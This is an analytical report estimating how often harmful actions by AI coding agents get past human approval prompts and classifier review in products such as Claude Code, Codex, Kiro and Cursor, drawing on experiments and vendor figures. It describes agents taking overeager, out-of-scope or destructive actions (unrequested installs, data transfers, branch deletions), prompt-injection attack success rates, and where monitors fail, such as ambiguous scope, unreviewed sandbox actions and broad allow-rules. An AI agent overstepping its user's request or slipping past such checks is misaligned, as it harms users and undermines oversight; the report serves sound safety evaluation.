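One mild action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, raises the overall approval rate. Participants approved the call 88% of the time and each of the other six actions between 21% and 35% of the time. Without the call, the overall rate falls to 32%.

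For a second group of 44 participants, a model reviewed the 18 actions first. It allowed eight and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. The participants then approved 46.1% of the overreach actions. Seeing ten prompts instead of 18 didn't make the participants any stricter. In designs of this kind, which include Kiro's and Copilot's, harm depends on both how much the model detects and what the user does with the referral.

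The remaining 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them as prompts. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, 148 (60%) ran. Participants had personally approved 133 of those, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

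After adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve each action (95% interval 8 to 32). Yan can't explain why people who had written rules approved more actions when prompted. These rules are much broader than typical allow-rules in coding agents, so the 60% doesn't directly apply to Claude Code users with saved rules.

### Why the two experiments disagree

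Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the harmful actions they saw, while Yan's participants under manual approval let through 40%. Fatigue can't explain most of this gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, but Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of harmful actions even early in their sessions.

Differences in the participants' attention are a more plausible explanation. Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish, and each prompt interrupted it, while Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions. Yan's participants had also just answered eight questions about what an assistant should do without asking, so permission was already on their minds. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Someone who has just refused one questionable action is probably more alert to the next.

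Yan's approval prompts described each action in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved. A coding agent typically shows the command itself, which takes even a professional more effort to read.

Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, while most of the overreach in Yan's study was mild or easy to fix. People presumably refuse dangerous actions more readily once they notice them, so this difference should have pushed the results in the opposite direction. The other differences between the studies must have been large enough to outweigh it.

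If a user reads a prompt about calling the airport, decides the call is a good idea and clicks "allow", the call is arguably no longer overeager. Some of Yan's 40.3% must be consent of this kind, so the figure overestimates the harm that gets past people. Few of the testers can have wanted the planted commands to run, though.

Anthropic's result is the closer match for coding agents, but it doesn't directly measure what developers do at work. People may read more carefully when their own files are at risk, or less carefully when nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome, though the design is simple and the effect is large. Vendors report that users approve 93% to 97% of real prompts, but most of those prompts are for harmless commands, so these figures can't show how carefully developers read at work.

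### What classifier review stops

Anthropic also ran the planted commands through auto mode, which blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The classifier did far better than people did on the same commands.

Testers and the auto mode classifier also tended to catch the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). Requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

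Real actions attempted by agents are harder to collect. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it had 52 overeager actions from its employees' sessions. Employees had refused some at the time, and the rest were flagged afterward. Anthropic found that auto mode missed 17% of them. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%.

How Anthropic collected and used these cases could bias the result in either direction. The set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also used the set to tune the classifier and choose its inputs, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. Some actions are in the set because an employee refused them, so it can't show whether people or the classifier would catch more. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto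 mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Larger test sets rely on invented cases. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send private data to outside parties, and auto mode missed 5.7% of them. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and initially measured a miss rate of 12%. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the rate fell to 7% across one set of attacks that Anthropic had seen and another that it had not.

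OpenAI reported similar results for Auto-review in Codex (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The reviewing model denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack. That rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers added deletions and data tampering, though they considered many of the extra misses too minor to be a concern.

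These percentages cover only actions that reach the reviewer. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the product sandbox and got no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. If an agent can do a kind of harm without leaving the product sandbox, the 90.3% figure does not measure how often Auto-review would prevent it.

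End-to-end attacks give a better idea of the combined effect. In a July 2026 test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran Claude Code and Codex through 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of runs in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% under Auto-review. Because the model and scenarios were the same, the ratio of the two success rates, about 0.31, is a fair estimate of the pass-through fraction. It is far higher than OpenAI's 99.3% denial rate would suggest, although the attacks differed and OpenAI changed Auto-review shortly after the test.

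The same test can't provide a fraction for Claude Code. In auto mode, no attack succeeded in 720 runs against each of three Claude models. But even in bypass mode the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 runs, which is too few to show whether auto mode made a difference. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the low rates may also reflect these particular attacks more than prompt injection in general.

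### Classifier review on ambiguous requests

Independent researchers obtained much worse results with deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as canceling old jobs or restarting services, in which the user's goal is clear but its exact scope may not be. They ran the requests in Claude Code's auto mode with Sonnet 4.6. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Auto mode also blocked 19.8% of the safe actions.

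Ji and colleagues then gave the same model the same requests in bypass mode. They measured safe success, which requires a run to finish the task without any unsafe change. The rate was 29.7% in bypass mode (38 of 128 tasks) and 32.8% in auto mode (42 of 128), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two percentages also can't be used to calculate a pass-through fraction, because a run can fall short of safe success either by doing damage or by leaving the work unfinished.

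In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later repeated the test on newer versions of three products. They found that the classifiers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. The agents also differed in how many out-of-scope actions they submitted for approval, with 24 from Claude Code and 84 from Codex. Out-of-scope changes occurred in 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's, which gives sandbox harm rates under classifier review of 10%, 42% and 19%.

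Yang and colleagues also found a likely reason for the high miss rates. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the benchmark's answer key might include a rule that users may delete only their own files, when the request never mentioned ownership. After the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the classifiers' miss rates on those 132 actions fell to between 8% and 26%. When the agents restarted the tasks with the rules included, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. These are best-case results, because the added rules came from the answer key and were therefore complete.

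The 81% and Anthropic's 17% don't contradict each other, and Ji and colleagues warn against comparing them. The 81% comes from requests designed to leave the limits open, while the 17% comes from overeager actions that someone at Anthropic noticed. A typical user's requests probably fall in between. It would help to know how users answer approval prompts for the ambiguous actions, since they know what they meant by the request. Neither study asked anyone to approve or reject those actions.

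OverEager-Bench found that agents running with approval off overstep less often when the limits are stated in the request. Classifiers also catch more of the remaining overstepping when the limits are stated. An analyst who combines a bypass-mode harm rate from vague requests with a pass-through fraction from clear ones will therefore underestimate the harm from vague requests under classifier review.

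### Pass-through fractions by setting and study

The table converts these results into pass-through fractions. Most are the share of harmful actions that a person or classifier allowed, without counting what the agent did after a refusal. The prompt-injection figure from Trajectory Labs is a ratio of attack success rates.

The fractions for classifier review range from 0.01 to 0.93, so the kind of harmful action matters at least as much as the setting. A fraction is most useful alongside a bypass-mode harm rate for the same kind of action. The planted commands give the cleanest comparison between settings, with fractions of 0.86 for manual approval and 0.11 for classifier review.

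| Setting | Study | Harmful actions | Pass-through fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | By definition | Any | 1 |
| Manual approval | Anthropic | Planted dangerous commands | 0.86 (0.83 early, 0.95 after 50 prompts) |
| Manual approval | Yan | Overreach in everyday tasks | 0.40 |
| Manual approval with user-written rules | Yan | Overreach in everyday tasks | 0.60 |
| Classifier review that refers cases to the user | Yan | Overreach in everyday tasks | 0.46 |
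| Classifier review (Claude Code) | Anthropic | Planted dangerous commands | 0.11 |
| Classifier review (Claude Code) | Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 0.17 |
| Classifier review (Claude Code) | Anthropic | Synthetic data theft | 0.06 |
| Classifier review (Claude Code) | Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic | Synthetic attacks | 0.07 (0.12 before changes) |
| Classifier review (Codex) | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions | 0.10 |
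| Classifier review (Codex) | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic prompt injection, three categories | 0.01 |
| Classifier review (Codex) | Trajectory Labs, reported by Anthropic | Prompt injection from start to finish | 0.31 |
| Classifier review (Claude Code) | Ji and colleagues | Unsafe actions on ambiguous requests | 0.81 |
| Classifier review (Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code) | Yang and colleagues | Out-of-scope actions on ambiguous requests | 0.54, 0.93, 0.80 |
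| Classifier review (same three products) | Yang and colleagues | Out-of-scope actions, limits stated | 0.08 to 0.26 |

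## How skipping approval grows with user experience

To use these fractions, an analyst needs to know how many real sessions run under each setting. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy provides some of this data, grouped by users' prior experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approve roughly 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40%.

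### What the curve measures

Both figures come from a curve that covers all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study also covered traffic from Anthropic's other customers, but the company can't group that traffic into sessions. The horizontal axis shows a user's session count on a log scale, so the distance from 50 to 750 is the same as from about 3 to 50. Between 50 and 750 sessions, the rate rises by about three percentage points per hundred sessions on average.

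Anthropic smoothed the curve with LOWESS, a method that fits a short trend line around each point. The bandwidth was 0.15, which normally means each fit uses the nearest 15% of the data. Smoothing reduces noise but would also blur a sudden jump.

Full auto-approve might include sessions that needed no approval, as well as those in bypass mode or fully covered by allow-rules. Someone who only wants code explained may never see an approval request, even under manual approval, because Claude Code reads files without asking permission. Questions like this are common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who opted in to logging, and 18.2% of the users' prompts were questions about existing code or behavior. If Anthropic counted sessions like these as full auto-approve, part of the 20% for new users doesn't reflect a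 decision to skip approval.

The remaining sessions, which aren't fully auto-approved, also differ greatly from each other. One might have a single approval and 199 automatic actions, while in another the user approved every command.

### Who reaches 750 sessions

Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, 152 days after the sign-up cutoff. To reach 750 sessions by then, even the earliest of these users had to average about five sessions a day. Someone who signed up in mid-December had to average more than eleven. The true figures must be somewhat higher, since data collection ended before publication.

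People who start five sessions a week could have reached 109 sessions at most, so they contribute only to the left part of the curve. The right end describes only unusually heavy users.

Users who reach 750 sessions may not spend more time than average with Claude Code, since they could be opening a new session for every small job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Spread over 35 sessions a week, that is 34 minutes per session.

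### Why the rate rises

Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise reflects "a steady accumulation of trust". *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports a similar pattern at a software company, where developers began in a mode that required approval for every file edit and shell command, then moved to an autonomous mode as their confidence grew. This is a team's general observation about its own tool, but it describes how the same people changed over time.

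The gradual slope is weaker evidence for trust than it may seem. The average rate of skipping approval would still rise smoothly if every user switched abruptly from approving each action to skipping approval entirely, anywhere from their 30th session to their 300th.

Anthropic also points out that Claude Code's default was manual approval. New users started with that setting whatever their preference, so some of the rise may come from people configuring the product to suit themselves. Allow-rules could have a similar effect even if users never open the settings, because sessions without prompts become more common as the rules accumulate. Some users may also have skipped approval because they were tired of it. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described the bypass flag as one way users avoided approval fatigue.

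If the old default explains much of the curve, the curve may be a poor guide to current use. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and Soldani reports that it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. New users who don't change their settings now get a classifier instead of approval prompts.

The curve could also rise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 90% of new users are light users who always auto-approve 18% of their sessions, and the other 10% are heavy users who always auto-approve 42%. The average near the start is 20.4%. If only the heavy users reach 750 sessions, the average there is 42%.

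This explanation requires large, stable differences between people. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of development work. This is consistent with the explanation, but a one-time survey can't show whether the developers had always differed or whether some had used agents for longer.

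People who dislike the agent may also quit before reaching high session counts. Anthropic (2026), in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that conversations with its chatbot, Claude.ai, succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow tasks, and about 4 after further controls for model, use case and country. Even with these controls, the company said the gap might reflect differences between early and late adopters, or the loss of people who had stopped using Claude, rather than learning. The approval curve is a smoothed average without such controls, so these alternative explanations are harder to rule out there.

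Experience may not always lead to more delegation. In the same research, long-standing Claude.ai users were less likely than newer ones to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through it with the model.

Finally, experience overlaps with calendar time. Even at ten sessions a day, nobody in the study could have reached 750 sessions before early December 2025, while the low-experience end of the curve includes people who were new in September. Anthropic found that the work also changed, with the share of sessions spent fixing broken code falling from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. If everyone skipped approval more often in February than in October, the curve would rise even if experience made no difference.

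### What following the same users would add

The explanations lead to different forecasts. Today's new users will eventually skip approval twice as often as they do now if individuals skip it more as they gain experience, but not if the curve only reflects which users remain at high session counts.

Anthropic could test this by checking how often people who reached 750 sessions used full auto-approve in their first 50. A rate of about 20% would mean that these users changed their behavior, while a rate already at 40% would mean that differences between users explain the whole rise. At 30%, each would explain about half. Individual histories would also show whether people switched settings once or accumulated allow-rules, and which users dropped out.

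Usage records wouldn't separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time, because each user gains both at once. To separate the two, Anthropic could compare people who reached their 100th session in October with people who reached it in January. The records also wouldn't show whether people skip approval out of trust or fatigue, since both can lead to the same setting, so researchers would have to ask them.

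### Interruptions

People who skip approval can still stop the agent. In Anthropic's study, users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the rise as a sign of "some form of active monitoring", in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

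That may be part of it, but longer turns also offer more opportunities to interrupt. In its later study, Anthropic found that each prompt led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If turn length differed as much between new and experienced users, the share of actions interrupted would have fallen from 1% to 0.75%. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, so this only shows that longer turns could explain the increase in interruptions. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

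The approval setting also affects the interruption count. Under manual approval, a user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, but without prompts the user has to interrupt the agent. If Anthropic didn't count refusals as interruptions, the interruption rate could rise as people stopped using manual approval, even if they objected less often overall.

Baumann and colleagues found that the open-source developers in SWE-chat interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how much of the final code the agent had written, and stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Users were far more likely to object after the agent had already acted, and in 45.7% of turns they responded with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work.

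None of these rates measures how much harm users prevented. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, it found that users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but the categories don't separate those cases. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found a similar mix of motives among users of web-browsing agents, who stepped in to break loops, enforce preferences and get past captchas, and sometimes to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo.

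Individual interruptions in SWE-chat vary just as much. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan, so the user was redirecting it before it had changed any code. In one case, a user asked the agent to update a README file, and it started running installation commands the user hadn't asked for. The user then interrupted it and repeated the request.

Monitoring prevents harm only if the user notices the problem in time, and a command that deletes a remote branch can finish in about a second. In a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday AI use, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users' oversight often lapsed without their realizing it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

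The pass-through fraction of 1 for bypass mode assumes that users never stop a harmful action before it takes effect in sessions without approval prompts. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands could be adapted to measure how often they do, by displaying a fake dangerous command in such a session and recording whether the tester interrupts. If testers stopped 5% of these commands in time, the fraction would be 0.95.

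### From the curve to a usage share

Even a perfectly accurate curve wouldn't give the overall share of sessions in full auto-approve, because it doesn't show how many sessions come from users at each level of experience. Suppose 90 new users run 5 sessions a week each and use full auto-approve in 20% of them, while 10 experienced users run 50 a week and use it in 40%. The new users contribute 450 sessions, 90 of them fully auto-approved. The experienced users contribute 500, of which 200 are. The share is

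$$\frac{90 + 200}{450 + 500} = 30.5\%$$

Averaging over users instead would give $0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 22\%$. With the invented harm rates used earlier, 10% without approval and 4% with it, the reweighted estimate would be 5.8% using the session share and 5.3% using the user average.

In general, let $n_k$ be the number of active users in experience band $k$, $s_k$ their average number of sessions per week, and $a_k$ the proportion of those sessions in full auto-approve. The usage share is then

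$$w = \frac{\sum_k n_k s_k a_k}{\sum_k n_k s_k}$$

Anthropic's curve provides only $a_k$. Without the other two quantities, $w$ could be anywhere between the curve's lowest and highest points.

The share can also change quickly. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic. If 100 new users joined the 100 people in the example, the share of sessions in full auto-approve would fall from 30.5% to 26.9%, even though nobody had changed their behavior.

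A usable weight would therefore need session counts and auto-approve rates for each experience band over the same stated period. The curve leaves out accounts opened before 19 September 2025, which probably include many of the most experienced users, so the bands would have to cover them. Scripted, non-interactive runs would need their own count, since Anthropic describes them as a substantial share of activity and there may be nobody present to approve anything. Sessions outside full auto-approve would also need separate counts for each setting, because they don't all have the same harm rate as manual approval.

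A vendor could avoid most of this by publishing each setting's share of all sessions directly, as Anthropic later did for bypass mode. The breakdown by experience would then mainly help forecast how the shares will change as new users gain experience.

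## What vendors report about the settings people use

Two vendors have published the share of sessions that start in bypass mode. In August 2026, Anthropic reported 25% for interactive Claude Code sessions. In November, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reported 13.4% for the command-line version of Amazon's Kiro. Only these two figures can be used directly as session weights in a reweighted estimate. The other vendor figures count users, actions or tokens, and some cover only the vendor's own staff.

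### Sessions that start in bypass mode

Anthropic gives no period for the 25% figure but dates the allow-rule figures published with it to June 2026, so the 25% is probably from about the same time. The figure covers only interactive sessions, not scripted runs. Anthropic classifies sessions by the mode they start in, which suits a reweighted estimate.

Comparing the 25% with Anthropic's February curve for full auto-approve can't show whether people were skipping approval more or less often by the summer. The curve may include sessions under manual approval that never needed a prompt, and those wouldn't count as bypass sessions.

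Anthropic doesn't break down the other 75%, which must have included manual approval, accepted file edits and some early use of auto mode. In the company's experiment, manual approval let through 86% of planted dangerous commands, and auto mode let through 11%. Guessing wrong about how the 75% divides between those two settings could therefore distort a harm estimate more than being ten points off on the bypass share.

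Kiro's 13.4% comes from a one-week sample of interactive command-line sessions, which excludes Kiro's desktop editor and web version. Giri and Raina don't say which week it was. They describe the source only as "internal data", which probably means Amazon's records of customers' sessions but could mean sessions by its own staff. The other 86.6% is easier to interpret than Claude Code's 75% because Kiro hadn't yet launched its classifier review, so those sessions ran with approval prompts except for tools that users had approved in advance.

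Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure counts someone who tried bypass mode once, or who only stopped the prompts for a test command, the same as someone who always uses bypass mode. Bypass mode's share of sessions would be about 0.6% if 62 of 100 users had each tried it in one session out of a hundred, but could be well over half if those 62 always used it.

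### Saved allow-rules

A session outside bypass mode can still run many commands without an approval prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026. It adds that "5% allow any shell command outright" and another 43% have rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python.

The wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, 48% of users have a rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, and only about 3% of the people with rules have kept all of them narrow. If they are shares of the people with rules, about 24% of all users have such a broad rule. The first reading seems more natural, but the two estimates differ enough that an analyst should try both.

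An interpreter rule such as `Bash(python:*)` allows every command that begins with `python`. Because a Python program can delete files or contact a server, Anthropic calls these rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command. That is a fair description of what the agent could do, but the agent may not usually work that way. To delete a remote branch, it would normally run `git push`, which a Python rule doesn't cover, so the user would still see a prompt. The rule removes the prompt when the agent uses a Python script, as it might to change a database. Sessions with interpreter rules therefore fall somewhere between manual approval and bypass mode, and nobody seems to have published a harm rate for them.

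OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed all commands beginning with `python`, which let those commands run outside the product sandbox. One user had a rule that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent with approvals and the product sandbox off.

The share of sessions with an allow-rule is probably higher than the share of users with one, because people who use the agent more have more chances to save rules. The share of users with a rule was also growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, it would have reached roughly 60% by September. But auto mode became the default in August, and people who see fewer prompts have less reason to write rules to avoid them.

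Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules but leaves them in the user's settings file, so they take effect again when the user switches to another mode. This could surprise someone who leaves auto mode to be more careful. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching to the mode that accepts file edits when he works on production systems, so that he can check each tool call by hand. A user who did this with an old rule allowing Python commands would get no prompt for them, even though auto mode would have reviewed them.

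### How often users see a prompt

In the same one-week sample, 15.8% of Kiro's tool calls triggered a permission prompt. Users approved 97.1% of the prompts, so they refused about one in 220 of all tool calls.

The 15.8% average includes bypass sessions, in which Kiro doesn't prompt for approval. If bypass sessions contained as many tool calls as other sessions, Kiro would have prompted before $15.8\% / 0.866 = 18.2\%$ of calls in the other sessions. If they contained three times as many, they would account for 32% of all calls, and the rate in the other sessions would be 23%.

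The rate is lower than Kiro's in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of its internal Codex use. In that snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions left the product sandbox, and these would have needed a person's approval in Codex's default mode. Much of the difference may come from the product sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratio depends on the task, the environment and the sandbox configuration.

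In both products, then, most actions run without anyone seeing them first, even under manual approval. This affects the pass-through fraction. If a fraction $q$ of harmful actions bring up a prompt and users approve a fraction $a$ of those, the pass-through fraction is

$$f = (1 - q) + qa$$

Anthropic's experiment placed every dangerous command in a prompt, so its 86% measures $a$. If $q$, the share of harmful actions that bring up a prompt, were only 80%, $f$ would be 0.89. No vendor has published $q$. It is presumably much higher than 15.8%, because the products are designed to show prompts for riskier actions, but it also depends on users' allow-rules.

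### How often users approve

Claude Code users approve permission prompts at almost the same rate as Kiro users. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in its August announcement. It doesn't explain the increase. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer objectionable commands. Growth in allow-rules should have lowered the rate, because people mostly write rules for commands they would have approved anyway, and those commands then stop producing prompts.

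Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for commands as a sign that many users click through reflexively. By contrast, it reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that people read plans. But users may reject a plan just to change one step, and there is little to change in a command to run the tests, so even fully attentive users might approve nearly every command.

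The approval rate also doesn't determine the pass-through fraction, which is the share of dangerous commands that users approve. If 10 of 10,000 prompts are for dangerous commands and users approve 97% of all prompts, they refuse 300. Those 300 could include all 10 dangerous commands or none.

Classifiers' decisions on real work have the same limitation. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of internal traffic from March 2026. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the classifier in Cursor, an AI code editor, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Neither rate measures how many of the approved actions were harmful. The two products also send different actions to review. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, calls that can be sandboxed run in the product's sandbox, and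 only the rest go to the classifier.

Counting sessions with a block can also overstate how often agents attempt something harmful. Gusto's engineers found that roughly 10% of their session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included an auto mode denial, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block, so Gusto could see this figure even if its agents made very few harmful attempts.

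### OpenAI, Cursor, GitHub and Google

OpenAI does not report what share of Codex usage is in Full Access, the bypass mode. The closest information is about Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues said in April 2026, about a week after Auto-review was released, that it accounted for most of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) used in Codex Desktop within OpenAI.

Cursor reports that the most active 10% of its users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. If usage within OpenAI is as uneven, Auto-review could account for most tokens there even if fewer than a tenth of the staff use it. Auto-review's share of sessions may also be much smaller than its share of tokens, because long sessions use more tokens and OpenAI promotes the mode as a way to run long tasks unattended.

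The reviewing model adds usage. A customer who posted *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high* on OpenAI's forum had a dashboard showing 12,092 turns, far more of them by the reviewer than by the models the customer had chosen. An analyst who treated those turns as sessions would greatly overestimate how much of the customer's work ran under Auto-review. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its token figure includes the reviewer's tokens.

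Anthropic's staff also seem to use classifier review heavily. Willison (2026) quotes two of them saying in an interview that "almost every single person uses auto mode" at the company. This was a general remark, not based on a count. Auto mode is the default for Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, so staff with no strong preference would tend to use it.

Cursor, GitHub and Google don't appear to have published the share of users or sessions under any approval setting. Cursor comes closest. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats under its Auto-review are interrupted at least once, but they don't say what share of chats use the mode. According to Rojas, GitHub also hasn't published how often people overrule Copilot's reviewing model.

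If GitHub publishes shares, their accuracy will depend on how it identifies each session's setting. Rojas reports that assisted permissions, Copilot's classifier review, override the `--allow-all-tools` flag once active. If a company's policy prevents them from activating, the command-line tool prints a warning and continues. Two sessions launched with the same command could therefore run under different approval settings, but counting flags would classify both as bypass mode.

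### Human involvement on Anthropic's API

The figures so far come from a handful of coding products. Anthropic's February 2026 study also looked at its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Anthropic estimated from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that 73% had a human involved in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

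Claude made these judgments from the text surrounding each call. When Anthropic checked them manually, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no human involved, but it sometimes counted a human as involved when none was. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages handles text written by people who aren't supervising it. Anthropic therefore regards both percentages as upper bounds on human oversight. Actual oversight could still be higher, because a customer might have staff who review the agent's output later, outside the text Claude could see.

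Being involved is also a much looser condition than approving an action, since someone who typed a request and then left the agent to work could count as involved. The 73% is at most a rough upper limit on the share of these calls that a person approved individually, and the true share could be far lower.

Estimated human involvement also falls as tasks get more complex. Claude detected it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks offer more opportunities for harm, an analyst who applied the 73% figure to every task would overestimate oversight on the tasks that most needed it.

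### Classifier review becomes the default

The published shares for Claude Code predate a change in the setting that most new users start with. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August (also reported by Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in.

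That exception lasted about six weeks. According to the Taiwanese tutorial *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), an update on 25 September extended the auto mode default to every plan. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) identifies the version as 2.1.283, and Anthropic's documentation confirms that interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default from that version on. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

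Cursor made Auto-review the default for new users when it launched the feature in June 2026, before Claude Code made a similar change. Existing users could turn it on in the settings, but some did so without realizing. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, the approval prompt for a terminal command included a pre-ticked checkbox for enabling Auto-review. Users who approved the command without unticking the box switched modes permanently. Any figure Cursor publishes for the share of users on Auto-review during this period will partly reflect that checkbox.

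Other vendors offer classifier review as an option. OpenAI added it to Codex in April, GitHub made it generally available in Copilot on 26 October, and Amazon launched it for paying Kiro users on 10 November. Price may affect how many people choose it. A week before the new default took effect, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens, whereas Kiro charges the user's plan for each action it sends to review.

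Kiro's internal trial gives some idea of how much classifier review reduces the number of actions users must decide on. Over one week of use by Amazon employees, permission rules handled about 70% of the agent's actions, and the reviewing model checked the other 30%. The model referred about 2% of those to the user, so users decided on about 0.6% of all actions, compared with 15.8% in the earlier sample of command-line sessions. Some of the drop could be due to differences between the two groups of users.

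The new default in Claude Code probably affected the use of manual approval more than the use of bypass mode. People who had never chosen a default moved to auto mode, and most of them would have been using manual approval. Those who had chosen another default might see a one-time offer to switch, and pinned defaults did not change. Anyone who started sessions with the bypass flag could keep doing so.

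The June figure for bypass mode might therefore still be about right, even though most of the other sessions have changed setting. It might also be far too high, because people who dislike prompts can now use auto mode instead of switching off every check. If half of the bypass sessions had moved to auto mode, the bypass share would now be 12.5%. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a share for any setting since the change. Kiro's figure is more recent, but Kiro still defaults to manual approval.

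### What each figure can weight

The share of sessions that use a given approval setting can be used to weight a per-session harm rate only for the product, period and type of session that the share covers. The table shows these limits for each of the main figures.

| Figure | Date | What it counts | What it can weight | What it can't weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% start in bypass mode (Anthropic) | Published August 2026, probably from about June | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Harm per session in bypass mode, before auto mode became the default | Scripted runs, current sessions, or any setting within the other 75% |
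| 62% have used bypass mode or "don't ask again" (Anthropic) | Published August 2026 | Claude Code users, ever | Nothing directly | Sessions or actions |
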